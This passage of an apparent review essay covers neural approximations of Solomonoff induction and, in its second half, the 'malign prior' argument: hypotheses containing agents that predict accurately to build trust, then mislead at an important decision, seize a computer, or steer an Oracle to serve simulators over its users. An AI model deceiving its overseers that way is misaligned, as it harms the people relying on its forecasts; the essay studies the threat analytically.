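Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) tried this at Google DeepMind in *Learning Universal Predictors*. Their method relies on sampling from the universal prior, which is much easier than calculating its probabilities. To draw a sample, one feeds random bits to a universal machine and records what it prints. In the toy machine described earlier, 17 out of 18 outputs that begin with 0101 continue with a 0. A network trained on many such outputs gets the lowest log loss by giving the 0 a probability of 17/18, the same probability the toy prior gives it.

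Grau-Moya and colleagues proved the general version. With limits on program length, running time and output length, a network that minimizes log loss on unlimited samples will match a limited version of the Solomonoff prior, which approaches the full prior as the limits rise. Their proof assumes that the network can represent the prior and that training finds the right parameters, and they call these assumptions unrealistic.

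For the experiments, they wrote a programming language with seven instructions. Each random program ran for up to 1,000 steps and printed at most 256 symbols. They trained five kinds of network in three sizes, each on 64 million sequences (500,000 batches of 128).

Nobody can calculate M's loss on these sequences, so the networks were compared with an upper bound on it, the length of the program that printed each sequence after its redundant instructions were removed. All the networks had a lower loss than this bound, even though they never saw the programs. But the bound is loose, because a much shorter program may print the same 256 symbols, so a loss below it doesn't show that a network is close to M.

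Another test used simpler sources, in which the probability of the next bit depends on a varying number of the bits just before it. The ideal prediction for these sources can be calculated, because an algorithm called Context Tree Weighting computes the exact Bayesian mixture over all of them. After training on such sources, the largest transformer matched this mixture on sequences of 256 bits, and the largest LSTM (an older design that reads one symbol at a time and updates a memory) came close. On sequences of 1,024 bits, the transformers failed and the LSTMs did best. The transformers' failure is a serious departure from the ideal, since M's guarantees hold for sequences of any length.

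Grau-Moya and colleagues also tested whether networks trained only on random programs could do other tasks. Transformers became slightly more accurate on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing strings. The networks had seen no human writing, so they can't have learned these patterns from people. But the tasks were artificial too, so the experiment didn't test whether such training helps predict the physical world.

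### What a low average loss can hide

Training never reaches the lowest possible loss. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* calculates how much prediction error the remaining gap can add. Let η be the number of bits by which a network's log loss exceeds M's, averaged over sequences drawn from the universal prior. The network's total squared error, averaged over all sources in the same way, exceeds M's by at most 0.69η. For a single source with starting weight w, however, the extra error can be as large as a constant times η/w.

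Suppose that a 20-bit program prints a sequence that begins with a string s, and that M gives s a probability of about one in a million. Someone copies M but replaces its next 1,000 predictions after s with one half. Each replacement adds at most one bit of log loss, and only on the one sequence in a million that begins with s. The average log loss therefore rises by at most about 0.001 bits, so training would look nearly perfect. But on the program's sequence, those 1,000 predictions are no better than coin tosses, while M would make at most 20 wrong guesses.

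Each additional bit in the length of a source's program can double the predictor's loss on that source. A low average loss therefore doesn't establish dominance, the property that limits M's excess loss on every individual source. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* suggests that this helps explain why language models can do well on broad tests and badly in rare situations.

One remedy is to train on more examples of the neglected sources. If they make up 1% of the training data, the remaining gap adds an average error on the order of 100η across them, however rare they were under the original prior. But someone has to know which sources matter before choosing the data.

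### Letting a network choose the programs

Most random programs print nothing of interest, so in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained two transformers together. A generator writes programs for a very simple universal machine, and a learner tries to predict the bytes those programs print. Both start with random parameters and train on no natural data.

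The generator earns a reward for programs that help the learner improve. Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding programs whose output was hard to predict, but a program can achieve that by printing random bytes, which have no useful structure. They instead chose a reward that compares the change a new sequence would cause in the learner's parameters with the change since the halfway point of training so far. A sequence the learner has already mastered causes almost no change, and noise should push the parameters in unrelated directions, so both earn little.

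They then tested the learner on text, pictures, sound, DNA and other natural data, all encoded as bytes. As they spent more computing power C on self-play, the loss L fell along a curve of the form

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-b}$$

where E is the level that the loss approaches, A is a constant, and b describes how quickly it gets there. The table compares b with values from earlier research on models that trained directly on each kind of data.

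| Test data | b with self-play | b with direct training |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 0.123 | 0.048 to 0.099 |
| Small colour pictures | 0.145 | 0.065 to 0.10 |
| Sound (8-bit) | 0.260 | 0.12 to 0.14 |
| Formal mathematical proofs | 0.129 | 0.17 |
| Program code in C | 0.116 | 0.17 |
| DNA | 0.435 | 0.01 to 0.06 |

Self-play could have a higher b and still predict text worse than training on text does, because its loss may approach a much higher level E, as Cowsik and colleagues expect when a model has no natural data. The values of b also depend on details of the encoding. With the colour values of the pictures in a different order, b was only 0.066.

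The comparison most relevant to Solomonoff induction used the same machine but replaced the generator with a fixed prior that favours short programs. The learner improved much more slowly. Cowsik and colleagues sampled 164 million programs from this prior and found none that printed a Fibonacci, geometric, quadratic or cubic sequence. The generator had found all four kinds by round 512 of its training, whereas random sampling would be expected to take more than 53,000 rounds.

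The universal prior is therefore a poor source of training data when computing power is limited. Changing how often each program is sampled can preserve universality, as with the unfair coin described earlier, but it gives some patterns much more initial weight. In self-play, the learner's progress determines which patterns get that weight.

After self-play, the learner could also pick up new rules from examples in its input, with no further training. When the task was to add numbers, it first guessed the most common bytes overall. After a few examples it began to copy earlier bytes confidently, but it became less confident after several of these guesses were wrong. After about four examples it added the lower four bits of each number correctly, and after about eight it added the upper four correctly too. Learners trained on the fixed prior showed little of this ability. The behaviour looks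 much like a Bayesian mixture discarding hypotheses, although a network could behave this way without computing anything like M.

Cowsik and colleagues distinguish universal structure, such as copying and nesting, from contingent information about a particular world. Self-play can provide only universal structure, so it could not teach a network the boiling point of water or the capital of France. They also trained a network on artificial grammars, which nest phrases inside phrases. This network did better than the one trained by self-play on text and code but worse on images, music and speech, as one might expect from a bias designed for language.

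Self-play can also prepare a network to learn from natural data. After self-play, a network with 24.4 million parameters needed 320 million bytes of sound to finish training, compared with 496 million from a random start. For images, it needed 421 million bytes instead of 588 million. The difference in loss between the two starting points had narrowed considerably by the end of training, so most of the benefit was faster learning, which a better prior also provides.

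This design gives the clearest evidence that a network can learn to predict natural data without learning from human text. Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, earlier trained models on random data passed through randomly initialized networks. According to Cowsik and colleagues, those models predicted unseen real-world data better as they grew. In self-play, people still chose the machine and the reward, and used the loss on web text and DNA to tune settings such as the learning rate. All the networks had fewer than 25 million parameters, so it is unclear whether the trends continue in much larger ones.

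### Training for short descriptions

Ordinary training lowers log loss without counting how complicated the network is. The minimum description length principle counts both the loss and the complexity. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have 10,000 pictures, and the sender wants to transmit a label of 0 or 1 for each. Sending the labels directly takes 10,000 bits. If a rule for predicting the labels from the pictures takes 500 bits to describe and correcting its mistakes takes 200 more, the sender needs 700. The principle selects the single rule with the lowest total, whereas Solomonoff induction averages over all hypotheses.

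Applying this to a network requires a measure of its description length. The number of parameters is a bad measure because large networks can often be compressed greatly, and each compression method captures some regularities and misses others. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues looked for a measure that would miss none in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025). They showed how to set a transformer's parameters so that it imitates a universal Turing machine, with the program stored in extra symbols at the start of the input. The description length of these parameters is then the length of the program. More layers allow the program more steps, and a longer input gives it more memory. As both grow, the lowest total description length for any set of labels comes within a constant of the best that any code of this kind could achieve.

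Shaw and colleagues also derived a measure that has the same guarantee and that standard training methods can work with. On an algorithmic task, the measure correctly favoured a simple solution they had built by hand, which also worked well on new examples. But when training started from random parameters, standard methods failed to find such a solution. Since the measure already favoured the simple solution, the difficulty was in the search. Even a perfect measure of simplicity doesn't ensure that a network finds the simplest explanation of its data.

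### Simplicity before training

Networks may favour simple patterns even without being trained to. Mingard and colleagues studied this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (*Nature Communications*, 2025). As Sterkenburg explains, they gave a network random parameters many times and recorded which Boolean function it computed each time. A Boolean function assigns a 0 or a 1 to every combination of yes-or-no inputs. Seven inputs have 128 combinations, so a string of 128 bits can represent each function. If all the functions were equally likely, each would have a probability of 2<sup>−128</sup>.

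The functions' probabilities roughly followed 2 to the minus C, where C is a measure of complexity based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which shortens a string by replacing repeated stretches with references to earlier ones. Functions with regular tables of outputs therefore came up far more often than irregular ones. The choice of distribution for the random parameters made little difference. Mingard and colleagues see a "qualitative similarity" to Solomonoff induction, because both allow every hypothesis in principle and give simple ones exponentially more weight.

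Sterkenburg finds the result interesting but objects to this interpretation. Lempel-Ziv complexity is one computable measure among many, and a network that favours functions with low Lempel-Ziv complexity has one particular bias. For example, a long table filled with the binary digits of pi has a short program, so M would give it a large weight. A predictor based on Lempel-Ziv would not, because the table's Lempel-Ziv complexity is high.

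Mingard and colleagues report similar results for other measures of complexity, so the finding doesn't depend on Lempel-Ziv. The finding doesn't answer Sterkenburg's objection, because Putnam showed that every computable predictor misses some computable patterns. Sterkenburg concludes that researchers should ask which kinds of data suit this simplicity bias. If patterns in nature tend to be simple in the same sense, the bias would help explain why networks learn them from limited data. The experiment with random parameters can't establish that natural patterns are simple in this sense, because it uses no real-world data.

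### Are language models already universal inductors?

Language models also learn by minimizing log loss on the next symbol, but they train mostly on human writing. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (Wan and Mei, 2025) argues that training such a model approximates the universal prior and that its predictions approximate Solomonoff induction.

Wan and Mei start from the fact that any predictor can compress data to about as many bits as its total log loss, using arithmetic coding. For each random seed, they define a program that contains the language model, the compressed data and the seed. The program decompresses the data and then uses the seed to generate a continuation. The sum of these programs' weights, written M̄(x), can't exceed M(x), which includes the weight of every program that prints x. Lowering the model's loss shortens the compressed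 data and so raises M̄(x).

To predict the next symbol, they divide M̄ for the data plus that symbol by M̄ for the data alone. This ratio is roughly the language model's probability for the symbol, multiplied by a factor that is the same for every symbol and so cancels out.

This argument applies to any computable predictor. On the sequence 101010..., Laplace's rule keeps giving each symbol a probability of about one half, while M gives the correct next symbol a probability close to one. If Laplace's rule replaced the language model in Wan and Mei's program, M̄ would still be no larger than M, and the division would return Laplace's probabilities, which are far from M's. Wan and Mei show that a language model contributes something to M, but not that its contribution is large or that its predictions are close to M's.

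They also build the model's parameters into the reference machine, so the parameters don't count toward the program's length. Ten billion 16-bit parameters would otherwise add 160 billion bits. Choosing the reference machine after training makes it easy for a model to look simple.

Wan and Mei also use their theory to recommend which examples of a task to show a language model. They suggest examples where the model had little confidence in the right answer. For classifying spam, emotions and news, these worked better than high-confidence examples. But many other theories of learning would also predict that surprising examples are more informative, so the result is weak evidence for a connection with M.

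Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, prove a more precise result about Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner averages the predictions of all possible settings of a model's parameters, giving more weight to settings that have predicted well. For n independent observations, and apart from smaller terms, the learner's total log loss is

$$n L_n(w_0) + \lambda \log n$$

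The first term is the total loss of the best parameter setting, w₀. The second is the extra loss from having to learn that setting, and λ is called the learning coefficient. In many standard statistical models, λ is half the number of parameters. In a neural network, λ can be much smaller because many different settings can give the same predictions, and a large region of good settings takes fewer bits to locate than a single point.

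With 100 parameters and λ = 50, learning from about a million observations takes around 1,000 bits. If λ is 10, it takes around 200.

Troiani and Murfet prove that M's log loss exceeds this by at most an amount that doesn't grow with the data. They build a single program that picks parameters at random and prints data from the model. It can't pick infinitely precise parameters at the start, so it first chooses a large region of possible settings and narrows it as it prints more. It narrows the region fast enough that the errors from imprecise parameters have a finite sum. The program's probability of printing any given data is therefore within a factor of about 5.2 of the probability the Bayesian learner gives them. M dominates this program, so M does nearly as well as the learner or better.

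The theorem shows that M can exploit the kind of simplicity that λ measures. It limits how much worse M can do than a Bayesian network, but M may do far better than the network if the data follow a pattern that no setting of the network's parameters can express. The theorem also requires that the model never give any outcome a probability near zero. The formula with λ requires independent observations, but the words in a text are not independent. Standard training usually produces one setting of the parameters, while a Bayesian network averages over all of them.

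Ebtekar and colleagues are more favourable and think that leading AI systems roughly approximate Solomonoff induction. They point out that transformers, and models that write out their reasoning before answering, are moving towards being able to carry out any computation. This lets a model express any hypothesis that M includes, but it does not show that training gives those hypotheses suitable weights. Shaw and colleagues' experiment shows how training can miss a simple solution that a transformer can express.

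Training on human writing also makes a language model's success hard to interpret. Grau-Moya and colleagues see an advantage in language models' training data, which match the tasks people care about. But a language model can state Newton's law of gravity because many books contain it, so this ability doesn't show that a network would discover the law through prediction alone.

### Orbits without Newton's law

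Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained these orbits with a law of force that also applies to falling objects and tides. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network trained to predict orbits would take the same step.

Vafa et al. (2025) used Newton's laws to simulate planets in many solar systems, with random masses, positions and speeds. They trained a transformer on the planets' coordinates, and it learned to predict orbits well, even in solar systems it hadn't seen. They then trained it further on a few examples of the force on a planet at different points of its orbit. If the network had been using something like Newton's law to predict orbits, these examples should have been enough for it to work out the force elsewhere, but its predictions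 were poor. When they searched for formulas that fit the predicted forces, they found nonsensical laws that differed from one sample of solar systems to another.

The same method works for games. In Othello, players can reach the same board through different sequences of moves. Vafa and colleagues assigned a random label of 0 or 1 to each board, trained a network on a few of the labels, and repeated this with many random assignments. A network that keeps track of the board should give the same label to sequences that lead to the same board, and often different labels to sequences that lead to different boards. The second test rules out a network that always answers 1. The networks they tested tended to give different boards the same label if the same moves were legal on both. They were originally trained only to predict legal moves, which doesn't require knowing the whole board.

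M might not arrive at Newton's law from these orbits either. The simulations left out the pull between planets, so Kepler's ellipses and Newton's law predict the same positions. M would give more weight to whichever took a shorter program, and more orbits of this kind would not change that. But M would do well at predicting the forces. If calculating the force took 300 bits of code on top of a program that already tracks the orbits, M's extra loss over any number of force measurements would be at most about 300 bits, plus the bits needed to specify the planets' masses. The network's failure to generalize from such examples is therefore evidence that it is not close to M. Some of the failure may come from the additional training, which changes the network's parameters, whereas M only updates the weights of its hypotheses.

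The test compares the network with a law that people discovered, so a network with an equally good but unfamiliar theory might seem to fail it. Vafa and colleagues' method reduces this risk because it measures which situations the network treats alike, not how it represents them internally. An unfamiliar but correct theory should also have produced consistent forces across solar systems, but the network's forces weren't consistent.

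More data don't seem to solve the problem. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that the failure occurs even with 20 billion symbols of training data and a network the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. It investigates why, and its subtitle states that "Inductive Biases Guide Learned World Models in Transformers". If networks need such biases to get from Kepler's laws to Newton's, people may have to supply some of the assumptions that lead to the deeper theory.

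Vafa and colleagues trained their network on simulated physics, so human text can't explain the gap between accurate prediction and a true model. The gap also matters in practice, because networks that did better on the researchers' tests also did better after further training on new tasks that depended on the true state of the system.

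## Could agents inside the hypotheses steer the predictions?

The programs in Solomonoff induction can predict well for reasons unrelated to whether what they describe is true, just as a network can predict orbits accurately without having learned the law behind them. In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a case of this that researchers call the malign prior. Some short programs might contain whole civilizations that predict our data in order to gain influence over people who rely on M.

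Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) sets out Christiano's argument in detail. It goes roughly like this:

1. M ignores running time, so a short program can simulate an entire universe for as long as necessary. One candidate is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few rules about their neighbours. It takes very little code and can produce very complicated behaviour.
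2. In some of these universes, evolution produces agents with preferences, who gradually gain control of their surroundings.
3. The agents discover that their physics is simple. They conclude that a program containing them has some weight in other people's universal priors. That program also needs a rule for reading its output from somewhere in the universe, such as one cell checked at regular intervals. The agents look for the places that the simplest rules would read.
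4. They work out who in other universes uses a universal prior for important decisions, and what data those people have given it.
5. They make the chosen places display the same data. The program's predictions are then correct, so it keeps its weight while its rivals drop out.
6. When an important decision comes up, they display whatever will lead people to decide as the agents want.

Humans could try this too. Xu imagines a program that simulates our universe and, from the year 2100, prints a 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 if there isn't. We would control that program's predictions by moving iron. The program is long and so has almost no weight, so a civilization with this aim would look for simpler ones. The agents would be especially tempted to influence decisions about which computer program to write and run next, because they could get people to write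 a program that creates them.

### A shorter route through another universe

A program containing a foreign civilization could be shorter than a direct description of our world. Xu illustrates this with an invented programming language called python^10, which works like ordinary Python except that every letter or digit outside quoted text has to appear ten times in a row. A program with 1,000 such characters grows to 10,000. But Python has an instruction, exec, that runs quoted text as code. A programmer can write exec with each letter repeated ten times and put the original program in quotation marks, for a total of a little over 1,040 characters. Nearly every program is shortest in this form, so if python^10 had a safety feature that Python lacks, the shortest programs would bypass it.

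Suppose M has to predict what a particular person types. A program could simulate the person and the room, the whole Earth, or the universe from its beginning. Simulating the universe takes the longest to run but may need the least code, because the universe probably started out simpler than the Earth is now. A program could also simulate a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours, and print what they say the person types. If that universe is simpler than ours, it could work like exec.

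Much of the saving in program length would come from not having to specify which camera the data comes from. An honest program has to pick out one camera on one planet, while agents inside a program can look for cameras whose data people use for important decisions. Suppose that it takes 400 bits to single out our camera from everything in our universe that could supply data, but only 2<sup>100</sup> of those sources feed important decisions. If the agents pick one of these at random, singling out our camera takes only 100 bits. If specifying their own universe and its output rule takes another 128 bits, their program has 2<sup>172</sup> times the weight of the honest one. If it takes 500 bits instead, the honest program has 2<sup>200</sup> times the weight of theirs. The dispute is largely about the actual values of these numbers.

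Xu calls this kind of gain the anthropic update. He guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a reference machine that suits a given civilization, and that perhaps one decision in a thousand is important. Agents who focus only on important decisions in those universes can give them a billion to a trillion times more weight, a gain of 30 to 40 bits.

An honest program could use the same trick if it contained a definition of an important decision. Christiano expects such a definition to take more code than a universe in which agents evolve and work out which decisions are important. Critics reply that if simple universes easily produce intelligent life, they should as easily produce simple computations, including one that finds important data and has no plans of its own. Nobody knows how to calculate how much code the definition or the universe would take.

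Xu estimates the length of the agents' program. Programs for the Game of Life take between 6 and 96 bytes, depending on the language. He uses the shortest, because agents would focus on people whose reference machine suits them, and says it contains only about 4 bytes of information. He allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, assuming it fits in an 8-by-8 square, and up to 2 bytes for the output rule. He puts the total at about 16 bytes, with a plausible range of 10 to 1,000. By contrast, he guesses that people would give M at least a million bytes of data before using it for an important decision.

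These figures are very rough, and nobody has found an 8-by-8 pattern that leads to intelligent life. The contrast between 1,000 bytes and a million also matters less than it seems, because the best program without agents steering its predictions might be far shorter than the data too. As Xu recognizes, the agents' program only has to be simpler than other programs that predict equally well.

### A few errors at the right moment

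Even if Christiano is right, the limit on M's wrong guesses holds however many civilizations its hypotheses contain. Suppose that only the true program and the programs with scheming agents remain, and that the agents' programs have 2<sup>60</sup> times the weight of the true one. Every wrong guess removes at least half of the remaining weight, so M can make at most 60 more, and agents who keep misleading people eventually lose their influence.

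But every error counts equally toward the limit, whenever it happens. Sixty wrong guesses in a century of weather forecasts would hardly matter. If agents can choose when an error happens, a single wrong forecast could cause an irreversible disaster.

Jessica Taylor (2017), in *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, describes people who want to know what someone will say after thinking for a year in a sealed room, and who ask a predictor to forecast the answer now. The agents could make it forecast a manipulative message that helps them take over the computer. People would learn that the forecast was wrong only when the real answer arrived a year later. Some forecasts can never be checked, such as when people ask for forecasts of two policies and adopt only one of them.

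Xu argues that the agents' program can predict correctly a million times and then mislead people without the added length of an instruction specifying when to switch. The program contains the physics of the agents' universe, and the plan to mislead people comes from the agents who evolve there.

The error bound also requires the data to come from a computable source. When people act on M's forecasts, the later data depend on M itself, so the bound may not hold for decisions that change the world being predicted. Some critics conclude that the malign prior is only a symptom of a more general problem with predictors that are part of the world, and that solving that problem would remove it. Christiano has doubted this because, for example, the agents' strategy still seems to work when everyone has reflective oracles.

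### What the agents would have to know

Agents inside a program can't see the program's output. In a Turing machine, a simulated universe exists on the work tapes, and nothing on the output tape affects the work tapes. The agents therefore can't observe which parts of their universe the machine reads, or whether a given state prints a 1 or a 0. For example, a machine with two work tapes, an input tape and ten internal states has 80 combinations of state and symbols. If each combination can print a 0, a 1 or nothing, there are 3<sup>80</sup> possible output rules, and guessing the right one would take about 127 bits.

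The agents could improve their odds by displaying the same message in many places, since each display would work for some of the possible rules. The honest program also needs a rule that happens to pick out our camera, and the people who built the camera did nothing to make that easier. Christiano thinks many more rules would pick up a signal from a civilization trying to send one than would pick out our camera. Xu considers the possibility that the simplest rules read places the agents can't control, such as a cell in the first moments of the universe, but answers that those rules wouldn't give an honest program useful data either.

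A 2024 post by the blogger nostalgebraist, included in the online list *Malign Prior Arguments*, raised a difficulty about computability. M is uncomputable, so agents in a computable universe can't simulate anyone who uses it. They can simulate people who use a practical substitute, but such substitutes usually have to favour fast programs, and a program that simulates a whole universe before it prints anything useful is extremely slow. The agents might therefore be unable to influence any predictor they can simulate, even if they can influence M.

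Timing is also a problem for the agents. Their universe has to simulate ours, including a predictor that runs a copy of their universe, which simulates ours again. Each copy runs more slowly than the one around it, so by the time the agents see which of their actions the predictor reads, they may have taken that action long ago.

The usual reply is that agents can reason about people without simulating them in full. One of ten experts advising a government can anticipate how officials will weigh the advice without simulating the whole government. Chess programs choose good moves with only a crude model of their opponents. But the agents' model of the predictor has to include other agents who are also modelling the predictor, and nobody has shown whether small errors in the model would grow with each layer.

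Even if the agents could do all this, they might prefer to use their computing power for something else. Xu replies that some universes may have plenty to spare, and that one study of other universes could let agents influence many decisions.

Civilizations with different aims could also cancel out one another's influence. But since weight falls exponentially with program length, a civilization whose program is ten bits shorter than any other has about a thousand times the weight of its nearest rival. Xu suggests that if a hundred civilizations had equal weight, each could act with a probability of 1% and get a hundredth of the gains on average. They couldn't communicate, so each would have to work out this arrangement by predicting what the others would do.

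People could make the attack harder by using precise details of recent history to choose the reference machine. Agents would then have to simulate that history exactly to learn which machine to target. Xu also notes that if everyone considered M too dangerous to use, nobody would gain anything by manipulating it. But some civilizations might have huge computers and start using something close to M before they recognized the danger.

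### Should a good reasoner expect simulators?

It might not be an error for M to give simulators a large weight, though the objections so far assume it would be. If most observers with our data live in simulations, an accurate reasoner should take that into account, however strange it seems.

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, argues in a review of Xu's essay that the problem would affect any sufficiently powerful AI of a certain kind, whether or not it uses M. She tells a story in which someone wakes up without memories in a chalk circle, surrounded by wizards who say they have summoned a godlike intelligence to save their world. The newcomer soon understands that world's laws, but not why she sees it through her own eyes rather than a milkmaid's. She works out that many simple universes contain civilizations with a reason to simulate exactly her point of view, since that would let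 them influence her decisions. She concludes that these simulators really summoned her, and she serves them instead of the wizards.

According to Kosoy, the attack needs a reasoner that prefers simple explanations and is intelligent enough to work out which civilizations are likely to exist. It also needs hypotheses about the reasoner's own observations. These hypotheses have to explain why the data come from this particular point of view, and the simulators provide a simple explanation. The conclusion depends on who is reasoning, since simulators would be much less interested in a milkmaid.

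Kosoy proposes a remedy called *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, in which hypotheses describe the physical world instead of one observer's data. For example, if someone throws a towel over an AI's camera, the AI should not become uncertain about the laws of physics, but an agent like AIXI may. Kosoy expects her theory to remove most of the simulators' advantage in description length, but not to eliminate all malign hypotheses.

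David Matolcsi's *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) makes its main argument without Solomonoff induction. In his story, humanity has a superintelligent Oracle that always gives its honest best prediction. People ask it whether their president is more likely to be satisfied in ten years if they fight their alien neighbours or give in to the aliens' demands for territory. By any normal calculation, fighting is the better choice.

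The Oracle, however, reasons that simulating an Oracle at such a moment takes few resources, so there may be millions of simulations for every real case. It expects the simulators to share the aliens' values, which seem to be more common among civilizations than human values. The simulators would therefore show the Oracle a satisfied president if it recommended giving in, and a dissatisfied one if it recommended war. The Oracle predicts that giving in will satisfy the president, and humanity loses the territory.

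Matolcsi thinks the people's biggest mistake was asking for a probability when they cared about expected value. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 Oracles in this position are in simulations. Giving in then has a 99.9% chance of leading to approval. But if the real decision affects a million times as much as each simulated one, getting it right is worth about 1,000 times as much as getting all the simulated ones right. People should then choose as if they were in the real world, even though they probably aren't.

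On this view, a prediction can be as accurate as the evidence allows and still be terrible advice. The Oracle's answer is right for most of the observers who receive it but wrong for the people who could lose real territory. Matolcsi's diagnosis doesn't depend on whether the Oracle or M gives simulators too much weight.

Weighting predictions by their importance is hard because someone has to specify what is important. Taylor considers a predictor that knows it is a physical object and gives more weight to versions of itself whose decisions affect more of the universe. If its measure of importance is wrong, aliens could exploit the error, for instance by offering control over a region that the measure overvalues. Instead of running simulations, they could build real planets that resemble Earth, which Taylor calls zoos, and use tiny robots to change what the person in the sealed room says.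 She doubts that anyone could get the measure right before having a predictor they trust.

### Wyeth's change of mind

Cole Wyeth, who studies AIXI, used to think that M described correct reasoning, so people should take simulators seriously if M gave them significant weight. He partly changed his mind in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025). People know that anything making predictions about our universe must be part of it, but the definition of M doesn't include this fact. Under that definition, the data could just as well come from the middle of a star or a cloud of dust, so a program that models our universe directly needs extra bits to place the sensor on a robot or a brain. Agents who simulate only decision-makers can do without most of those bits, which Wyeth thinks gives them an undeserved advantage.

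He calls the universe where people use M Predictoria and the one that tries to influence them Adversaria. To compare their weights, he quotes a calculation by Wei Dai, who assumes that both universes have the same physical laws, P, and differ only in how they start. The shortest programs for data from the real Predictoria and from one of Adversaria's simulations then have lengths of roughly

$$K(P)+K(\text{Predictoria's start}\mid P)+K(\text{location of the planet})$$

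$$K(P)+K(\text{Adversaria's start}\mid P)+K(\text{location of the simulation})$$

The simulation technology doesn't make the second program longer, because it develops as the universe runs. If the remaining terms are also about equal, each simulation has as much weight as the real Predictoria. Adversaria might run a trillion simulations, which together would have a trillion times the weight. But if each simulation takes 40 more bits to locate than the real planet, this advantage disappears, because 2<sup>40</sup> is about a trillion.

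Dai argues that the simulations need not lose weight when an important moment passes without interference, because the simulators can end a simulation soon after they interfere and use the computing power to restart from a version of Predictoria in which nothing unusual has happened. They would then always have simulations that match the data so far.

Wyeth agrees this is possible, but expects the effect to fade. The program has to specify when the simulators interfere, which favours moments with short descriptions, and there are few of those. For example, descriptions of up to ten bits can pick out at most 2,047 moments. People in Predictoria should eventually learn that they aren't in a simulation of this kind, although the fear of interference might affect their predictions for many years.

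Wyeth lists what Adversaria would need:

- laws and starting conditions with a short description
- intelligent life that evolves without any code to define intelligence
- evolution that happens early enough for the program to specify the time cheaply
- inhabitants who care very much about influencing other universes, which Wyeth suspects would be a philosophical mistake
- a great deal of computing power
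- possibly, a way to coordinate with other universes that are attempting the same thing

Predictoria has to be computable and preferably simple, and its inhabitants have to be able to reason about Adversaria.

Because M includes every program, a long list of conditions weakens the argument less than it usually would. If only one simple universe in a thousand meets a condition, the condition puts the agents at a disadvantage of about ten bits. Xu likewise compares the argument to a claim that at least one suitable universe exists. Conditions that might fail in every universe are a more serious problem. If no computable civilization can predict how people will use an uncomputable prior, adding more civilizations doesn't help.

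Wyeth now thinks the argument has no obvious logical flaw, but guesses that M is probably not malign in practice. He compares the argument to a proof of God's existence, "I think, therefore God exists." On this reasoning, finding oneself a conscious being and not a rock would be surprising unless a conscious creator wanted company. He originally expected Solomonoff induction to reject such reasoning, but now believes it gives the reasoning more weight than people would. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* proves that AIXI goes wrong in some ways because it treats itself as separate from the world. The argument for a malign prior has no comparable proof and still depends on informal estimates of program lengths.

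### Limited predictors and trained networks

Nobody can run M, so the practical question is whether systems that people can build have the same weakness. A predictor with strict limits on program length and running time would exclude almost any program that fully simulates a universe, including Adversaria and our own, so the remaining programs would have to predict by shortcuts. One of the best might be a compact reasoning system with goals of its own. It could predict accurately for years and save its errors for an important decision without violating the regret bound. Commenting on Wyeth's post, one participant said they might pay $400 for an explanation of why error bounds rule this out.

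Suppose a speed prior adds a one-bit penalty for every doubling of running time. A universe that takes 10<sup>60</sup> steps before its agents can interfere then gets a penalty of about 200 bits. In the camera example, this would turn the agents' lead of 172 bits into a deficit of about 27. But an honest program that simulated our whole universe might get just as large a penalty, and the agents would then keep their lead. The speed prior helps only if some honest program can predict the data much faster.

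Fast programs may not be safe either. Xu reports an argument by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger about programs that search for a neural network and then run it. Ensuring that the network is efficient could slow the search, so the fastest program overall might contain a network that wastes some of its time, and the network could use that time to pursue other goals. Taylor adds that a program doesn't need to simulate aliens to be influenced by them. It could work out in general terms that its planet is probably one of many copies, which might take very little time.

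Christiano applies a similar argument to neural networks, whose design and training also make some hypotheses more likely than others. Taylor thinks the problem could arise in very large convolutional networks, which apply the same parameters at many places in an image and could in principle run the Game of Life. A network without this reuse needs separate parameters for every step of computation, so simulating a universe would take an extremely large number of them. According to Taylor, Christiano considers networks without this reuse probably harmless.

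The experiments that trained networks on random programs do little to test this, because Grau-Moya and colleagues stopped every program after 1,000 steps, far too few for a civilization to evolve. Today's networks might also be too weak to work out what distant civilizations want. Kosoy warns against relying on this weakness for protection, because it would disappear as systems became more capable.

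*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) examines the same worry for AI systems trained to predict data, including the possibility that a future AI simulates a predictor to influence it. The risk depends largely on how the model represents the "cameras" that supply its data. If it represents them as particular physical devices, there is no reason for its predictions to account for simulated ones, but if it is very uncertain about how they work, it may assign some probability to a simulation producing all its data.

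This matters most when people ask about unlikely situations. Suppose a model assigns a one-in-a-billion chance to being in a simulation whose creators want to influence it. That possibility hardly affects its answers to ordinary questions. But suppose people ask it to assume an event that the simulators would certainly arrange, and that has only a one-in-a-trillion chance of happening in the real world. The model should then assign a simulation 1,000 times the probability of the real world. The chance of being in a simulation therefore limits how unlikely an assumed event can safely be.

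Even people who take the argument seriously don't consider it urgent. Matolcsi writes that it probably won't matter in the real world for some time, and that a truthful Oracle is hard to build and its advice is dangerous to follow for more ordinary reasons. The newest post listed in *Malign Prior Arguments*, last edited in February 2026, is Wyeth's from April 2025.

Sterkenburg's doubts about Solomonoff induction as an ideal for machine learning are another reason for caution. If trained networks resemble M only loosely, a flaw in M is weak evidence of a flaw in them. A network could still behave well until an important moment and then pursue its own goals, but we need experiments on networks to find out whether training produces ones that do this.

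## What happens when seeking truth is made an agent's goal?

An agent that runs its own experiments might discover things that a passive predictor never would. AIXI can run experiments, but it seeks information only as a means to reward.

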